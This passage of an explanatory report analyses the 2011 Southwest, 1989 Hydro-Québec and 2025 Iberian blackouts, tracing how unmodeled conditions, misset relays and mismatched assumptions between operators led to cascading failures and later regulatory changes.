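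When the Hassayampa–North Gila line disconnected, it was carrying 1,391 MW. About 77 percent of that power moved to Path 44 and 23 percent to the networks in the middle. An automatic scheme at San Onofre would disconnect all five lines of Path 44 if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps, or about 3,100 MW.

| Time | What disconnected | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line | 5,900 amps |
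| 15:27:49 | A generator in Mexico, 156 MW | 6,200 amps |
| 15:28:16 | IID's two Coachella Valley transformers | 6,600 amps |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer, then 444 MW of its customers | up to 7,800 amps, settling at 7,200 |
| 15:35:40–15:37:41 | Transformers and a power plant around Yuma | 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | IID's El Centro–Pilot Knob line | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | More generators in Mexico, 432 MW | 9,500 amps |
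| 15:38:02 | The S Line between IID and San Diego | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | All five lines of Path 44 | – |

The two Coachella Valley transformers linked IID's 230 kV lines to its 92 kV network. Power from the lost line pushed them to 130 percent of their normal rating. IID had set their relays to disconnect them at 127 percent, so both went offline within 40 seconds. This overloaded the Ramon transformer. IID had meant to set that transformer's relay to 120 percent but mistakenly set it to 207 percent, which delayed the next failure by about four minutes.

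The loss of generation at 15:37:58 was also automatic. A protection scheme on the S Line disconnected generators in Mexico to keep a transformer at IID's El Centro station from overloading, although the transformer was at only 38 percent of its normal rating. Without those generators, San Diego drew even more power through Path 44. In the investigators' simulation, if the scheme had cut the S Line but left the generators running, Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amps. IID would still have collapsed, but San Diego would probably have kept its power.

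No operator was watching the 8,000-amp threshold. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which ran most of the state's grid, was trying to bring Path 44 back below a different limit, 2,500 MW, and believed it had 30 minutes to do so. It called on small power plants that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. Nobody told San Diego's utility to disconnect demand, although the utility estimated that it could have disconnected 240 MW in about two and a half minutes.

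Once Path 44 opened, the area south of it had far too little generation to meet demand. Relays shed up to 75 percent of the San Diego utility's demand within 1.3 seconds, but generators in Mexico and then San Diego also disconnected, and by 15:38:38 the whole area had lost power. The blackout cut off 4,293 MW of demand and 1.4 million customers at San Diego's utility, about 2,200 MW and 1.1 million customers in Baja California, 929 MW and 146,000 customers at IID, and 389 MW and 70,000 customers at APS. Restoring power to all customers took up to 12 hours.

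### What the operators had not seen or studied

IID's operators could see only one or two substations beyond their own network, so they watched the load on their transformers jump without knowing that a line in Arizona had failed. They had no warning from IID's study for the day either. For everything outside IID, the study used a regional model of a summer peak, with 1,118 MW flowing on the Hassayampa–North Gila line and over 1,000 MW more generation in the area than was actually running. September 8 was as hot as a summer peak, but power stations had already begun their autumn maintenance.

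More than 600 MW of the missing generation belonged to a plant in Mexico that fed a substation that IID partly owned. CAISO knew the plant was out and had posted the outage on its public website, but neither IID nor APS knew about it. The investigators simulated 600 MW of extra generation at that substation, with 600 MW less in Arizona. In that simulation, losing the line loaded the Coachella Valley transformers to about 111 percent, well below the relay setting.

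APS did no next-day studies. It relied on seasonal studies and a manual of contingencies worked out in advance, and its state estimator and contingency program were not yet in operation. After the line failed, APS told the regional reliability coordinator that the line would be back within minutes. But the phase angle between its two ends had widened to about 72 degrees, and a relay blocked reconnection above 60. Reducing the angle enough to reconnect would have required shifting about 1,800 MW of generation. APS had no way to measure the angle while the line was out of service, and the coordinator, believing the line would soon return, took no action on Path 44.

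Operators also paid little attention to equipment below 100 kV, which the rules generally excluded from the "bulk electric system." The Coachella Valley transformers were excluded because their low-voltage side ran at 92 kV. IID's neighbors did not study the effects of losing these transformers, although the 92 kV network ran parallel to the higher-voltage lines and took 168 MW of the lost line's flow. That year, Baja California's utility had shared a draft study with IID that suggested losses on the higher-voltage lines could harm the 92 kV network, but IID did not reconsider how it treated the transformers.

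The same gap affected the protection schemes. Southern California Edison owned the scheme at San Onofre but had not studied its effects, because it had classified the scheme as a "safety net" and believed such schemes needed no study. When the scheme first operated, both San Onofre reactors also shut down, although they remained connected to the grid to the north.

A model of the whole region would not have been enough, since the regional coordinator already had one. It included the Coachella Valley transformers, but staff had not flagged them for monitoring. The coordinator's next-day study also used inaccurate figures for power transfers between areas. When the coordinator reran the study after the blackout with the actual transfers, the results showed the transformers overloading past their relay settings. The coordinator's real-time model also used half the transformer impedance that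 its planning model did, which changed the transformers' calculated load by about 16 percent.

### A warning inside IID's own model

Some of the problems were inside the area that IID modeled. Forty-four minutes before the line failed, IID's contingency program calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would load the other to about 139 percent, enough for its relay to disconnect it. The operator did not have the display open, and the program had no audible alarm. Even if the operator had seen the result, IID's practice was to wait for a loss before starting more generation. That would have been too late, because its fastest turbines needed about ten minutes and the relays needed less than one.

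A verifier with the relay settings and IID's own network data would have rejected that plan without any data from Arizona. FERC and NERC think that if IID had acted on the warning, it might have kept both transformers. In this respect, the blackout supports stricter checking, as long as a failed check forces someone to act.

The wider grid was considered secure based on limits for each major route. Hassayampa–North Gila was at 78 percent of its limit and Path 44 at 59 percent, but FERC and NERC judged both limits invalid. Engineers had derived them without accounting for IID's transformers or the protection schemes. Nobody had studied the conditions of September 8, although the regional coordinator's policy was to operate only under studied conditions. The coordinator had inferred from that policy that normal operation could never cross a limit that would start a cascade.

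### When local proofs do not add up

Checking a large system all at once is often impractical, so computer scientists check its components separately. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove that each component meets a guarantee as long as an assumption about its surroundings holds. These proofs combine into a proof about the whole system only if each component's assumption follows from what the others guarantee.

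In an example with invented numbers, a city imports 1,200 MW over three parallel routes. One operator, East, owns two of the routes. Another, Valley, owns the third, a weaker network between East's two. The flow divides in the ratio 8:3:1.

| Route | Owner | Normal flow | Flow after the main line fails | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | East | 800 MW | 0 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Northern line | East | 300 MW | 900 MW | 1,000 MW |
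| Valley network | Valley | 100 MW | 300 MW | 150 MW |

East proves that no single loss overloads any of its lines, assuming that Valley's network stays connected. Valley proves that its network survives any single loss of its own equipment, assuming that no more than 150 MW passes through from outside. Both proofs are valid. Then the main line fails, 300 MW flows into Valley's network, and its relays disconnect it. All 1,200 MW moves to the northern line, which also disconnects, and the city loses power after a single initial failure.

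To make the proofs fit together, East could guarantee that Valley never receives more than 150 MW. A quarter of the imports passes through Valley once the main line is out, so East would have to limit imports to 600 MW, half of what the city takes now. Alternatively, East could stop assuming that Valley stays connected and plan for losing it too. The northern line would then have to carry all the imports, which limits them to 1,000 MW. This is a smaller cut, but it protects only the city, not Valley's own customers.

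Matching assumptions can still be circular. Suppose East guarantees a flow of at most 150 MW as long as Valley stays connected, and Valley guarantees to stay connected as long as the flow is at most 150 MW. Neither guarantee is broken if the flow jumps to 300 MW at the same moment Valley disconnects. To rule that out, each guarantee has to last slightly longer than the assumption behind it, so that neither can fail first. The operators therefore have to agree on timing as well as megawatts. IID's plan would not have met that requirement, because it assumed ten minutes to respond when the relays allowed 40 seconds.

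An operator also has to know which assumptions to state. IID could hardly have asked APS for a promise about a line whose failure IID had never studied. The regional coordinator had drafted a common nondisclosure agreement to make data sharing easier, but as investigators were finishing their report, fewer than 30 of about 100 organizations had signed it.

### What operators now have to model and share

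FERC and NERC made 27 recommendations. Among them, every transmission operator should study the next day's operating conditions, using current data on outside networks and including any lower-voltage equipment that could affect the bulk system, and share the results with its neighbors. Operators should also study how protection schemes interact. The regional coordinator soon began monitoring the Coachella Valley transformers, and IID planned to raise their relay settings to 150 percent and add a third transformer. But IID also corrected the Ramon relay setting from 207 percent to the intended 120 percent, a change that the investigators said made another cascade more likely.

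Revised NERC standards that took effect in 2017 require transmission operators to study the next day's conditions and to assess the grid in real time at least every 30 minutes. Each operator must list the data it needs from others, and those who receive the list must supply the data. Since 2021, planners have also had to review automatic protection schemes at least every five years and check for harmful interactions between them.

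The list must include data on outside networks and lower-voltage equipment only where the operator considers it necessary. NERC's newer definition of the bulk system still starts at 100 kV and automatically includes a transformer only if at least two of its voltages reach that level. Transformers like those at Coachella Valley, which step 230 kV down to 92 kV, are therefore excluded unless someone makes a case for including them.

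## The 1989 Hydro-Québec collapse and a hazard missing from the model

In Ohio and Arizona, operators lacked information about their own or their neighbors' power lines. The Québec collapse was caused by a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that follows an eruption on the sun. On March 13, 1989, the storm shut down the province's whole grid in about a minute and a half, and more than six million people lost power. Engineers had been recording the effects of such storms on power grids for twenty years, but the settings that protected Hydro-Québec's voltage equipment did not allow for a storm this strong.

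### From a solar eruption to a saturated transformer

The sun occasionally throws out billions of tons of charged gas. If the gas reaches the Earth, usually after a day or more, it raises the electric currents that circle the magnetic poles, about 100 km above the ground, to a million amperes or more. These currents fluctuate, which changes the magnetic field at the ground and induces an electric field, measured in volts per kilometer (V/km). The electric field is strongest over rock that conducts electricity poorly, such as the Canadian Shield, where most of Hydro-Québec's grid stands.

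A long power line, connected to the ground through a transformer at each end, offers the current an easier path than the rock does. The electric field changes over seconds to minutes, while the grid's own current completes 60 cycles a second, so the added current is nearly direct. Engineers call it a geomagnetically induced current. For a single line that runs parallel to the field, it is

I = EL / (rL + R₀)

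where E is the electric field, L the line's length, r its resistance per kilometer with the three wires in parallel, and R₀ the resistance of the transformers and ground connections. As an illustration with invented values, take a field of 2 V/km, a line of 300 km, r = 0.005 ohms per kilometer and R₀ = 1.5 ohms. The field then drives 600 volts through 3 ohms, giving 200 amps, or about 67 in each wire. A line twice as long would carry only a third more, because its resistance also grows.

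Those 67 amps matter because even a large transformer normally needs 10 amps or less to magnetize its steel core, according to *Geomagnetic Storms and Long-Term Impacts on Power Systems* (Kirkham, Makarov and colleagues, 2011). Alternating current magnetizes the core equally in both directions, to just below the steel's limit. A direct current shifts that balance, so the core saturates during half of every cycle and the transformer draws a sharp pulse of current each time. The pulses absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and they contain harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the grid's frequency. Symmetrical distortion produces only odd multiples, so even ones are a useful sign of a geomagnetic storm.

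On a 500 kV line in British Columbia, engineers measured induced currents of up to 10 amps in each wire. In their model, the magnetizing current of a transformer bank rose from 0.32 to 35 amps, and its reactive demand reached about 1 percent of its rating. That extra demand from one bank doesn't threaten a grid, but a geomagnetic storm saturates transformers over a wide area at the same time.

### Seven compensators in 59 seconds

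Hydro-Québec generated much of its power at dams in the north and sent it about 1,000 km south over 735 kV lines. To hold the voltage steady over that distance, it relied on static compensators, devices that quickly supply or absorb reactive power. Seven of them supported the lines from the James Bay dams. When the voltage began to fluctuate on the evening of March 12, operators corrected it by hand, but a few hours later the compensators began to disconnect.

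Kirkham and colleagues give the times of these disconnections to the second. The intervals for the events that followed come from *Space Weather Effects on Power Transmission Systems*, a chapter by Béland (of Hydro-Québec's research institute) and Small.

| Time, March 13 | What disconnected |
|---|---|
| 02:44:17 | A compensator at Chibougamau |
| 02:44:19 | A second compensator at Chibougamau |
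| 02:44:46 | Four compensators at Albanel and Némiscau |
| 02:45:16 | The compensator at La Vérendrye |
| about 02:45:24 | The James Bay dams |
| about 02:45:30 | The Churchill Falls power station |
| 02:45:32 to 02:45:50 | The rest of the grid |

Accounts differ by a few seconds on when the final collapse occurred. NERC's *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* (2012) places the collapse 25 seconds after the last compensator disconnected and 84 seconds after the first.

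The five lines from James Bay had been delivering 9,450 MW, about 44 percent of the 21,350 MW that Hydro-Québec was supplying. Relays began disconnecting customers as the frequency fell, but they could not offset so large a loss quickly enough.

Restoration took more than nine hours. In a statement two days later, reproduced in the Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989*, Hydro-Québec said that 17 percent of its customers had still been without power at noon. Kirkham and colleagues put the number without power at only 3,500 customers by 11:00. The utility's figure seems more credible, since Barnes, Rizy and colleagues (1991), in *Electric Utility Industry Experience with Geomagnetic Disturbances*, also found that 83 percent had been restored after nine hours. Some essential equipment on the James Bay lines was out of service, and local networks failed under the Monday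 morning demand and the extra heating needed in cold buildings. The induced current does not seem to have directly damaged any of Hydro-Québec's equipment, but two transformers at a James Bay power station failed from high voltage after the grid broke apart.

### Why the protection made things worse

Harmonics can overheat a compensator, so a relay disconnects it when they exceed a set limit. A low limit makes sense if the harmonics come from a fault in or near one compensator, because the other six can support the grid while engineers inspect that one. During the storm, saturated transformers sent harmonics to all seven. The relays disconnected the compensators just as the transformers were absorbing more reactive power, so the grid lost voltage support when it needed more.

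The storm was a common cause of the disconnections, like the untrimmed trees in Ohio. Treating the compensators as independent would have made losing all seven within a minute look impossible. Suppose each one disconnects by accident once a year, independently of the others. After one disconnects, the chance that at least one more will follow within a minute is about 1 in 88,000, and the chance that all six others will is less than 1 in 10³⁴. These figures are illustrative, but no realistic rate of independent accidents would make losing all seven likely enough to plan for.

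Hydro-Québec later found that the compensators could have withstood the harmonics and that their limits had been too low. Kirkham and colleagues report that none of the seven would have disconnected under the limits the utility then adopted. Even so, the grid might not have survived. Gérin-Lajoie and Guillon cite later simulations in which the transformers' extra reactive demand and the action of tap changers could together have caused a voltage collapse. Tap changers restore customers' voltage, but this draws more current from a weakened grid.

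The storm was an unmodeled condition, meaning one that affected the outcome but that the operator's model neither represented nor allowed for. Hydro-Québec had designed the grid to survive a list of contingencies that did not include losing seven compensators in a minute, so even a correct proof that the grid would survive everything on the list would not have applied.

A better model could have covered this failure without including any solar physics. The N-1 criterion covers the loss of a line whether lightning, a tree or a technician causes it, and a model could similarly allow all the compensators on a corridor to disconnect together for any reason. That would be a sound overapproximation of how they can fail, but Hydro-Québec would probably have had to send much less power south every day to stay safe under that assumption. Checking the relay limits against what the compensators could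 withstand would have cost far less, but someone would first have had to suspect that the limits were wrong.

### What engineers knew before 1989

Solar storms disrupted telegraphs in 1859 and again in 1921. Barnes and colleagues list induced currents that engineers recorded in transformers between March 1969 and September 1972. They also cite a study of direct current in power transformers that Léonard Bolduc, a researcher at Hydro-Québec's institute, published with J. Aubin in 1977 and 1978. In July 1982, the magnetic disturbance was measured at Hydro-Québec's Boucherville substation.

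There had also been a warning about relays. During a storm in 1979, harmonics twice caused a relay to disconnect the line in British Columbia, and engineers there added a filter to prevent this. But they did not publish their account until 1989, and Kirkham and colleagues think it was probably the first to report harmonics measured on a working grid during a storm.

The hazard was known, at least in its general form, but left out of the model. Hydro-Québec had reason to expect that a geomagnetic storm would saturate transformers. Engineers had much less evidence that the resulting harmonics could disconnect a whole corridor's compensators within a minute, an effect that a model of the grid would have had to include.

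The same omission caused problems elsewhere even after 1989. New Zealand's grid company, Transpower, considered its risk low because its lines were fairly short and the country lies at middle latitudes. In November 2001, a geomagnetic storm caused a relay to disconnect the compensator serving Christchurch, and a transformer in Dunedin failed within a minute of the storm's onset. Béland and Small suspect that the transformer was already deteriorating, since saturation alone should not destroy one so quickly. Two years later, a relay in southern Sweden that was too sensitive to harmonics disconnected a line and caused a blackout of 20 to 50 minutes.

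### Changes at Hydro-Québec

Hydro-Québec permanently raised the compensators' limits. During a storm alert, it also stops the relays from disconnecting them, so excessive harmonics only trigger an alarm. The utility accepts some risk of damage to a compensator in order to keep the grid running.

The utility also installed capacitors in series with many of its long lines. It had planned them before the blackout to make the grid more stable, but they also block direct current. Since completing them in 1996, the utility seems to have measured less distortion during storms, though Béland and Small caution that it is hard to be sure.

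Instruments at eight substations compare the positive and negative voltage peaks, which become unequal when transformers saturate. If the difference reaches 2.2 percent, or a storm reaches 8 on the nine-point Kp scale of geomagnetic activity, operators cut the maximum flow on major lines by 10 percent, suspend tests and bring as many lines as possible into service. Béland and Small conclude that the main grid can now operate through "any realistic geomagnetic storm." Their conclusion depends on how strong a realistic storm can be, which regulators later had to quantify.

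### How NERC chose 8 volts per kilometer

In May 2013, FERC ordered NERC to write standards for geomagnetic storms. One of them, TPL-007, makes grid planners test their models against a benchmark storm with a peak electric field of

E = 8 × α × β V/km

where α adjusts for magnetic latitude and β for the local ground. At 60 degrees magnetic latitude or above, over rock like Québec's, both are 1. At 55 degrees, α is 0.56, so the field is 4.5 V/km over the same rock. At 40 degrees or below, α is 0.1.

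The benchmark is supposed to have a return period of about 100 years, meaning that events at least that severe occur once a century on average. NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) describes how its drafting team derived the benchmark from magnetic measurements made every ten seconds in northern Europe from 1993 to 2013. The team calculated the electric fields that the recorded variations would have induced in Québec's rock and averaged them over squares about 500 km wide. It then extended the resulting curves by eye to a 100-year event, which gave a range of 3 to 8 V/km, and chose the top of that range.

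As a check, the team fitted four statistical models to the largest fields in the data.

| Data and method | 100-year field, best estimate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value each year | 3.6 V/km | 2.7 to 10.3 |
| Same, adjusted for the solar cycle | 4.0 V/km | 2.9 to 12.3 |
| All days above 1 V/km | 3.4 V/km | 2.7 to 5.6 |
| Same, adjusted for the solar cycle | 3.7 V/km | 3.0 to 5.8 |

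The team preferred the last model, which uses more of the data and allows for the sun's eleven-year cycle. Under that model, 8 V/km leaves a comfortable margin. But both models based on yearly maxima have upper limits above 8 V/km, so the margin depends partly on the choice of method. The record also covers only 21 years and begins four years after the Québec blackout.

### Whether the benchmark is severe enough

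NERC considers the 1989 storm likely to recur more often than once a century, so a 100-year benchmark should be at least as severe. Yet Barnes and colleagues estimated that fields of about 10 V/km probably caused the blackout. Their early estimate isn't directly comparable with the benchmark's 8 V/km, which is an average over 500 km, but it makes the benchmark look less conservative.

Much of the dispute concerns the averaging. The field in a small area can be two or three times as strong as in neighboring areas. NERC argues that such peaks have little effect on the whole grid. It simulated a network 500 km across, raising the field to two and a half times its normal strength in one 100 km square at a time. The current changed noticeably in only a few transformers. This is a reasonable argument about voltage collapse across a region, but it is less reassuring about individual transformers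 inside the square.

FERC approved the standard in September 2016 but told NERC not to base the benchmark solely on averaged data. In *Trades TPL-007-2 NOPR Comments*, industry groups opposed further changes, arguing that planners should first gain experience with wide-area effects. NERC kept the 8 V/km benchmark and added a second test for local peaks, described in its *Supplemental GMD Event Description* (2017). A working draft discussed in NERC's *2013-03 Meeting Notes* (2017) used 17 V/km, the estimated 100-year peak at individual measuring stations.

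Neither test is meant to reproduce the storm of 1859, the largest on record. Scientists can't calculate that storm's electric fields directly because nobody took the necessary measurements. NERC cites an analysis that puts the storm's return period anywhere from 70 to 600 years and concludes that it was probably rarer than a 100-year event. Passing the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that a grid would withstand a repeat of the 1859 storm.

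Experts also disagree about what such a storm would do. Some studies predict that it would destroy many large transformers, which can take months or longer to replace. In its 2012 assessment, NERC rejects that prediction and expects voltage collapse instead, with power returning in hours or days. Kirkham and colleagues simulated the western North American grid after the loss of every transformer next to the nine long lines that have no series capacitors. In the simulation, less than 0.3 percent of demand went unserved and no cascade followed. But they concede that nobody has solid information about a storm as strong as the one in 1859, and they note that in such a storm shorter lines might carry enough current to endanger transformers too.

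NERC's *TPL-007-4* addresses the mechanism behind the Québec blackout. Planners must remove from their models any compensator or other equipment that harmonics would disconnect, then check whether the grid still holds. They must repeat the assessment at least every five years, at both high and low demand. To do this, they need to know which equipment harmonics would disconnect. *Assessment Guide GMD Harmonic Impact Asset Withstand* (2019), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, warns that a study of reactive power alone is incomplete.

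### The storm of May 2024

The geomagnetic storm of May 2024 reached G5, the top of the US government's five-level scale. It had little effect on power grids, which Astronomy's *March 13, 1989* credits to changes utilities made after the Québec blackout. New Zealand's grid operator used measures based on local research to reduce the currents the storm induced, according to work cited in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025).

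The changes probably helped, but the absence of a blackout doesn't show how much, because the electric field under any particular grid may have stayed well below its benchmark. Measurements of induced current are a better test. Planners can feed the recorded magnetic disturbance into their models and compare the calculated currents with the measured ones to find errors in the ground and network data, without waiting for a storm strong enough to cause a collapse.

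## The 2025 Iberian blackout and equipment that behaved differently from its model

Hydro-Québec's compensators were set to disconnect at limits that were too low, and nobody noticed until a storm tested them. On April 28, 2025, solar plants, wind farms and rooftop panels across Spain disconnected in a similar way, on a mild, sunny day. Shortly after 12:33, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours.

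ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published a 472-page final report on March 20, 2026. They found many interacting causes rather than a single one. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations had shown the grid to be N-1 secure all morning. Those calculations relied on assumptions about how power plants would respond to rising voltage, but many plants responded differently.

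### How high voltage spreads

A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current. Its net output is roughly

Q = BV² − XI²

where B and X are constants of the line. A heavily loaded line consumes more than it produces. A lightly loaded one has a surplus, which pushes the voltage up. Spain's 400 kV lines are often lightly loaded because regional solar plants supply nearby demand, as EPRI (2025) pointed out in a presentation on the blackout. Something has to absorb the surplus. Operators can connect shunt reactors, which are large coils, and power plants can absorb reactive power too.

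If a plant that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the surplus grows. The voltage nearby rises by about

ΔV ≈ V × ΔQ / S

where ΔQ is the absorption lost and S measures the strength of the grid at that point. At 400 kV, with an illustrative strength of 11,000 megavolt-amperes, losing 165 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) adds 6 kV. That may be enough to trigger another plant's overvoltage relay.

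Whether a cascade follows depends on how closely the relay settings are spaced relative to the voltage rise from each disconnection. Suppose 20 plants have settings scattered at random between 420 and 440 kV, an average of one per kilovolt. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.5 kV, it triggers another 0.5 disconnections on average, and the sequence ends after about two. If each raises it by 1.5 kV, it triggers another 1.5, and the cascade will probably continue until few plants remain. A study that assumes every relay trips at 440 kV can't reproduce this cascade, because none of its simulated plants would disconnect at 425 kV.

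### Half an hour of oscillations

The trouble began with oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. One started at 12:03, at about 0.6 cycles per second, and lasted nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's account, traces it to a probable control fault at one solar plant in Badajoz. The panel attributed it more broadly to unstable converters in part of southern Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A slower oscillation, of a kind long known on the European grid, followed at 12:19.

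Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure for damping the swings. They reconnected 400 kV lines to tie the grid together more tightly. They cut exports to France by 1,300 MW in two steps, and exports to Portugal by 545 MW. They also switched the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 MW. These measures had damped the swings by 12:22.

But each extra line produced reactive power, and lower exports left the lines across Spain more lightly loaded. Red Eléctrica cut exports mostly by reducing output from solar plants in the south, which had also been absorbing reactive power. During the oscillations, voltage had dropped as low as 375 kV in places, so operators had disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. They had to reconnect the reactors by hand as the voltage recovered. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to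 ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

Red Eléctrica also decided to start another gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help control voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start and would have been ready at 14:00.

### From the first disconnections to the collapse

From 12:32:00, voltages rose at many substations. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Because they were operating at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to active power, they also absorbed less reactive power when more absorption was needed to limit the voltage rise. At a power factor of 0.98, a 500 MW cut removes about 100 Mvar of absorption.

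| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of solar and wind disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
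| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar. When it disconnected, voltage on its 400 kV side rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. The loss of generation was not large, since a grid that follows the N-1 criterion should survive losing a nuclear reactor about three times that size.

As generation disappeared, the frequency fell, and relays automatically disconnected pumps at hydroelectric stations and then other customers. Shedding load is the right response to a shortage of power, but it unloaded the lines further and raised the voltage. The direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 MW to France during the shortage because it was still in constant-power mode.

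According to the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the European grid. The simulations therefore don't support the commentators who blamed a lack of inertia. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, also rejects inertia as the cause, along with the idea that there was simply too much renewable energy.

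### What the studies assumed and what the plants did

Each day, Red Eléctrica calculates how many conventional plants it needs to keep voltage under control. In a statement accompanying its report, Red Eléctrica (2025) said it had made the usual calculations for April 28, "always assuming that all groups comply" with the regulations. Nuclear, gas, coal and large hydroelectric plants had to adjust their reactive power to hold a target voltage. The panel found that several large plants delivered the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time.

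The 75 percent figure comes from the Spanish rules, under which a plant passed if it met the requirement in three quarters of the five-minute samples in an hour. A plant could miss three samples an hour and still comply. The rapid rise in voltage and the collapse together took about 90 seconds. Even full compliance would not have justified assuming that the plants would respond when needed, and the rules did not specify how fast they had to respond.

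Renewable plants mostly followed the rules, but this was part of the problem because the rules did not require them to react to voltage. Red Eléctrica knew they would not and counted on the conventional plants to do so. But it found that renewable plants missed their power factor requirements in about 22 percent of cases, mainly at low output.

The relays differed from the assumptions in a more dangerous way, because many were set below the required values and some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. A 2020 order requires a plant on the 400 kV grid to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour, while older plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. Spain allowed the grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, so even correctly set relays left little or no margin. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules.

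Several of these relays measured voltage on the plant side of a transformer, which was the wrong side for protecting the grid. Many Spanish renewable plants share a collector substation, where a transformer raises 220 kV to 400 kV. Its tap changer adjusts the ratio between the two voltages, but slowly. Suppose the taps hold the collector at 230 kV when the grid is at 385 kV. If the grid rises to 418 kV before the taps move, the collector reaches 250 kV, above its normal limit of 245 kV, while the 400 kV side is still within its own limit. Red Eléctrica infers that something like this happened near Granada. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes the same mechanism.

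Red Eléctrica could not observe generators below 1 MW individually. It saw them only as a reduction in demand, so when rooftop panels disconnected, demand seemed to rise. Around 12:22 it recorded an unexplained increase of 845 MW and later attributed nearly 700 MW of that to small units. Another 317 MW followed in the minute before the Granada trip. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, show panels disconnecting as transmission voltage rose.

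In a model-based guarantee, the rule that a plant must absorb reactive power is a specification for the plant. Red Eléctrica instead used it in the world model for its calculation, to describe what the plant would do. A verifier using the same model would have proved that the grid could survive losing the Granada transformer, because the remaining plants in the model would have held the voltage down and stayed connected.

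### Twelve failures or one wrong model

Red Eléctrica argues that the event went far beyond the N-1 criterion. Its report lists the day's problems in order and counts each oscillation, failure to absorb reactive power and improper disconnection, reaching N-12.

This count makes the event look less foreseeable than it was. The N-1 criterion covers the loss of one element and whatever that loss causes, so if losing a transformer raises the voltage enough to disconnect a solar plant, both losses belong to the same contingency. Most of the later items on the list followed from the voltage rise that the earlier ones had contributed to. And a plant that wasn't absorbing its share of reactive power at 12:32 had probably been behaving that way for some time, so this was an existing error in the model rather than a new failure.

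Red Eléctrica has a stronger case about the oscillations, which were not on the list of contingencies and led operators to change the grid in ways that made voltage harder to control. Still, an N-1 check of the changed grid might have found the danger if the model had represented the plants realistically.

### Who was responsible

The panel did not assign liability. Others have been less reticent, and each party's account stresses somebody else's part.

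Red Eléctrica blames plants that didn't control voltage and plants that disconnected when they should have stayed on. It says its own reactors and relays worked correctly. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 found insufficient capacity to control voltage, failures in planning and premature disconnections, according to *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025). These findings would put part of the blame on Red Eléctrica and part on the plants.

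The large generating companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, which states that it assigns no blame but mostly describes problems with how the grid was run. Fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for April 28 than for any earlier day that year. One generator became unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, perhaps too quickly for their software to assess the effects. EPRI adds that it is unclear whether Red Eléctrica met its own published requirement for a minimum number of conventional generators.

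In a statement published by Strategic Energy, renewable energy associations argue that the rules did not let renewables control voltage until Spain changed them on June 12, 2025. Their claim is compatible with EPRI's presentation, which says that many plants had long been required to have this capability, but that nobody used it.

The panel's findings support parts of all these accounts. Plants underperformed, but the operator also had too little automatic equipment to compensate. Whether voltages were acceptable before the blackout depends partly on the limit chosen. Red Eléctrica says they stayed within its range, which went up to 435 kV, whereas EPRI says they rose into an emergency range that morning.

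The data behind these arguments remain hard to check. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) relied on information that companies provided voluntarily. Of the 67 companies asked for permission to publish their data, one agreed without conditions. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that European investigators also had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies. The investigators never established why some plants disconnected.

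### A first of its kind, with warnings

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls this the first blackout in continental Europe's connected grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose. ENTSO-E's shorter description, "the first of its kind", does not cover the rest of the world or mean that engineers had never considered the mechanism.

A joint task force of two engineering organizations, IEEE and CIGRE, had already described overvoltage instability in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (2004) and noted that at least one grid had experienced it. In their description, lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than generators can absorb. In the Spanish cascade, relays also disconnected the generators altogether, but individual disconnections of that sort were familiar in Spain. According to EPRI's review, high voltage had been disconnecting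 plants and customers there for several years, most notably in the weeks before the blackout.

Between 11:04 and 11:09 that same morning, voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations, and two transformers serving the railways disconnected while the 400 kV grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica's report calls this a prelude to what could have happened elsewhere. Nobody seems to have treated it as evidence about other transformers in the hour and a half before the blackout.

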